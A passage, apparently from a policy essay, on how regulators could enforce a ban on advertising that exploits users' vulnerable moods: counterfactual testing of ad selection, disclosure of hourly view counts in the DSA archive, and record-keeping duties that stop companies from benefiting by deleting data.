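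An inspector could then test the system by copying a set of user profiles, removing the late-night viewing from one copy, and checking whether the system selects the advert less often for that copy. This would show whether late-night viewing affects the selection, without exposing anyone to the advert. It would not show that late-night viewing indicates insecurity, so the inspector would still need the volunteers' diaries. The platform could answer that people who watch dieting videos are interested in dieting. If that were the whole explanation, the system should show them the advert about as often when they watch the same videos at noon.

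### The disclosure that the ban would need

Enforcing the rule would depend on disclosure. Users of the stop-smoking app need to know its techniques before they can agree to them, and the authority needs the records in paragraph 5. If the DSA's advert archive included hourly view counts, a journalist could notice that a supplement advert runs mostly at midnight, without learning who saw it.

More detailed records should stay with the authority and approved researchers. If a record linking adverts to individuals' low moods were public, it could easily be used to choose whom to target next. For the same reason, the volunteers should record their moods with the researchers, not the platform.

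The ban must also avoid rewarding companies for staying ignorant. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog argues that the "reasonable certainty" threshold in the proposed Digital Fairness Act helps make its limits on personalised adverts and prices narrower than they look. Under the model rule, a company would not have to diagnose its users, but it would have to keep records that would let someone else find the pattern. If it deleted them, the authority could treat their absence as a breach of paragraph 5 without proving anything about the 19-year-old's evening.
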